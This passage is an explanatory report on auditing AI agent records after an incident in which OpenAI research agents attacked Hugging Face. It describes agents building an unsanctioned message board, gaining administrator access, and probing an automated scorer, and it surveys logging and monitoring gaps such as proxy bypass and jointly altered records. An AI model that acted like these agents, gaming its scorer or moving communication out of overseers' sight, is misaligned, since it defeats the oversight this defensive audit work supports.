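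The first set therefore contained perhaps a third of the relevant activity at most, even though OpenAI had chosen it by looking for the attack. The investigators could not have learned this from those transcripts alone. They needed a second record, the message board, to measure how much was missing.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every evaluation transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the board's location and the prefix agents gave their messages. There were 1,196, of which 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier set overlapped with this one, and the two combined gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts. Selection no longer depended on whether an agent's behaviour looked suspicious, but the rule would miss an agent that took part without accessing the board.

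### What was missing

When the investigators repeated their test on the larger set, an analysis agent found the exact tool call behind 93 of 100 random messages. METR believes that six more came from agents in the set, although the search did not find the specific action. The rows of the accompanying table add up to 101, so one message seems to appear twice. METR concludes that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages. That seems reasonable, because if the true share were 95%, a sample of 100 would contain 99 or more messages from these agents only about 4% of the time.

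An agent's transcript could be incomplete. Some transcripts stopped early, and three of the sampled messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours after their writers' transcripts ended. Container resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state, also erased its recent activity. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

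*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the record, from fidelity, whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log that notes a database call but omits the query covers the action but lacks the detail to reconstruct it. Most of the agents' actions on the board were covered, but the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, which lowered their fidelity.

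The board was an incomplete record of what the agents told each other. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, the software repository in which the agents had built it, but the investigators did not check that figure carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained some tool records that did not reflect what had actually run.

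### How the investigators rebuilt the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the times in between with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for places where a tool result had shown an agent the real time, then assumed that the messages between two such places were evenly spaced. If messages *a* and *b* have known times, the estimate for a message *m* between them is

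*t*(*m*) ≈ *t*(*a*) + (*m* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) × (*t*(*b*) − *t*(*a*))

Suppose message 200 dates from 14:00 and message 240 from 14:10. The formula puts message 212 at 14:03. If message 201 was a command that took eight minutes, message 212 came after 14:08.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times, estimating each one from its neighbours and comparing the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so this test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in stretches with few known times. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Times read from tool results were accurate to within seconds, and estimated times to within a few minutes.

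These estimates are good enough for an hourly chart of activity, but they cannot establish which of two agents acted first if their actions were 30 seconds apart. One event seemed to happen long before the message board existed, and METR suspects a misordered transcript, a bad estimate or a misclassified event.

### What rested on OpenAI's word

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to compare them with. They also relied on the company for the search that selected the transcripts, the 20 true times and the date OpenAI copied the message board, 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR considers it unlikely that they materially altered its contents but cannot rule it out.

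Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked the work but expect other errors remain. They noticed no deliberate deception but doubt they would have detected it.

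According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to have broad access in such cases, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such access would reduce reliance on a company's word, but it would not restore records the company never kept.

### When both records are wrong

A match shows that two records agree, not that either is true. If a harness removes every warning from the model's replies before writing them to both the trace and the transcript, reconciliation finds no difference.

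An exact record of a reply does not prove that the reply is true. If the model wrote "I moved 12 reports" after moving 11, the message still matches its generation. An accurate log also does not prove that the agent was allowed to act. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) explains that a log can show that an agent used its authority without showing whether that authority was still valid at the time. To determine that, an investigator needs a record of when someone granted the authority, what it covered and whether anyone had revoked it.

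Capturing the reply before the harness can change it would expose the missing warnings. *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) do this with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. AgentLoupe reads each request just before encryption and each response just after decryption. It also records system calls, such as those that start a program or open a file, and labels each with the chain ID of the model interaction that led to it.

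AgentLoupe must attach to the right encryption functions to capture traffic, so it would presumably miss a program that used a different encryption library. It also limits each captured piece of traffic to about 128 KiB, so an auditor should check that long prompts were captured in full.

Some evidence suggests that a log kept outside the harness can expose altered records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. A perfect score on 28 cases is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%, and a determined forger might make changes that are harder to detect than the injected ones.

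### Who wrote an unmatched message

Reconciliation cannot establish where an unmatched message came from. The source could be the harness, an operator, a user, another agent, or the model itself if a trace was lost.

Two of the sampled messages show how the gap can mislead. An agent wrote both during a period that a container reset later erased. The reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, and in its reasoning the agent mentions seeing messages it did not remember sending. Someone with only the transcript and the agent's account could easily have concluded that another agent wrote them.

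Access records don't always identify the writer either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential until early July. A log of that credential's use could trace a message to OpenAI's research environment, but it could not by itself identify which agent wrote it.

Giving each agent its own credential would narrow the possibilities. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that uses a credential to sign every call an agent makes to a service. For each call, the component records the agent, the person it acted for, the target and the outcome. The agent never holds the key that signs these records. But a signature identifies only the key, not the person who used it, so an intruder who took over the component could sign in any agent's name.

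### Calls that nobody recorded

If a harness sends most calls through a proxy but contacts a backup model directly, the proxy does not record the direct calls. A backup reply that appears in the transcript can still be flagged as unmatched, but one that the harness discards appears in neither record, so reconciliation cannot detect it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains why checking the log more carefully can't reveal an omitted action. An operator who leaves an agent's rule-breaking action out of the log can submit the same entries, with valid signatures, as an operator whose agent never broke the rule, so no test of the entries can tell the two apart. Anchoring the hash chain with an outside party doesn't change this. The paper suggests that sufficient evidence would require something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

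Sequence numbers help investigators detect missing generations if the software that generates the reply assigns them. If an inference engine numbers a run's generations from 1 to 60 and the proxy has traces for all except number 41, investigators can tell that one is missing. If the proxy did the numbering, it would count from 1 to 59 and leave no gap. Agent Flight Recorder has a similar weakness. Its chain reveals a missing batch of events, but not an event that someone left out before the batch was closed.

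For commercial models, an auditor can compare the traces with the provider's usage counts. In an invented example, the provider counts 1,000 requests and 2.40 million output tokens for a run, but the traces contain only 988 requests and 2.31 million tokens, leaving 12 requests and 90,000 tokens to explain. Both sides have to count retries and failed requests in the same way. The comparison works best when the run has its own API key, and it can't detect calls to another provider or through another account. This check is only a suggestion, though it seems to take little work.

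A recorder can also stop for a while. *Agent Authenticator* describes a recorder that sends a regular signed signal, called a heartbeat, so that stopping the recorder leaves a provable gap. The gap would show when recording stopped and resumed, but not what happened in between.

### Evidence for tool results

A generation trace can show that a model generated a request to run a command. The result comes from other software, so the trace cannot show that the command ran or that the result is genuine. The recorded input to later calls contains the result as the harness supplied it, so even a false result will match the transcript.

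The best evidence is a record from the tool's side. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions, according to its timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Most of the detail came from logs recovered from an outside sandbox the agents used as a base. The agents had administrator rights there and could have changed those logs, so it matters that Hugging Face also compared the actions with logs from its own platform. Like METR's team, Hugging Face had to rely on models to read the records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events.

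A service's logs are weaker evidence of why an agent acted than of what it did. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. The investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. An analysis agent classified the main motive of 100 sampled agents as learning about the scorer in about 60 cases and finding solutions or other agents' runs in about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate.

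*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue receipts as a matter of routine:

1. The service checks the agent's authorisation and performs or refuses the action.
2. It encrypts a description of the action so that only the agent's owner can read it.
3. It signs the encrypted receipt and submits it to a public append-only log.
4. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that authorisation and checks each signature.

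The harness cannot remove a receipt, because the receipt never passes through it. However, the service has to cooperate, and a command that edits a local file involves no outside service. *Agent Authenticator* labels local actions as reported by the agent's own software, which at least warns the reader. Kernel records like those *AgentLoupe* collects would be better evidence, provided that the agent had not taken over the machine.

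### One party with both records

An operator who controls the trace and the transcript can delete a reply from both, and the two records then match. A hash chain without an outside copy won't reveal the deletion.

This limit applied to the July investigation too. The investigators compared the board with the transcripts, but OpenAI had supplied both. If someone had removed an agent's transcript and all its board messages, the investigators would still have traced 99 of 100 messages. Nothing suggests that anyone did this. During the first visit, OpenAI supplied the full copy of the board that later exposed the weakness of its first selection, and for the third visit it supplied a much larger set of transcripts. The test was good evidence that no records were missing by accident, but much weaker evidence that nobody had removed any deliberately.

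Some of the strongest evidence in the case came from records that two companies held separately. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Such a match could be false only if both companies' records were wrong in the same way.

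That separation happened by accident in the attack, but developers can arrange it in advance. In the *Agent Authenticator* design, each signed call includes the latest hash of the record chain, so every service contacted keeps evidence that the operator cannot withdraw. A simpler arrangement would send each generation trace to an outside custodian as soon as the harness receives the reply, because a copy made after an incident protects only against later changes.

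### Records that no longer exist

Investigators can sometimes estimate a lost detail from what surrounds it, as they did with the times, but they cannot recover the text of a lost reply this way. Tests that work without a trace can suggest whether a model probably wrote a given message, but only if the message survives. When a reset erased a stretch of an agent's transcript, the message board preserved the agent's posts, but apparently not the reasoning and tool calls around them.

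Investigators can recover replies that a reset removes from the transcript if the model server was set up before the run to store each generation outside the container. Reconciliation would then list those replies as unused generations, and the investigators would know that part of the transcript was missing and what the model had written there. Storing the time with each generation would take a few bytes, and the investigators would not have had to interpolate it.

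### Failures and the records that reveal them

In the table, "used" means only that investigators or the affected companies relied on the check in the July incident, not that anyone measured its error rate.

| Failure | Record that would reveal it | Status of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The harness changes a reply before logging it | The response as captured outside the harness | Tested on 28 injected faults, according to a preprint |
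| Investigators receive only some of the relevant transcripts | A random sample from a second record, traced back to the transcripts | Used |
| An agent writes under a shared identity | A signed record for each agent | Proposed |
| A call bypasses the proxy | The provider's usage count, or numbers assigned by the inference engine | Proposed |
| The recorder stops for a time | A signed heartbeat with a gap in it | Proposed |
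| A service's result is false or altered | The service's own log, or a receipt it signed | Logs used, receipts proposed |
| A local command differs from its record | System calls captured in the kernel | Capture tools described, no error rate for this use |
| One party changes the trace and the transcript together | A copy or hash that another party has held since the run | Separate company records used, routine custody proposed |
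| A reset erases recent activity | Generation traces stored outside the container | Proposed |
| Actions appear at the wrong time | A time stored with each call, or clock readings in tool results | Clock readings used and checked against 20 true times |
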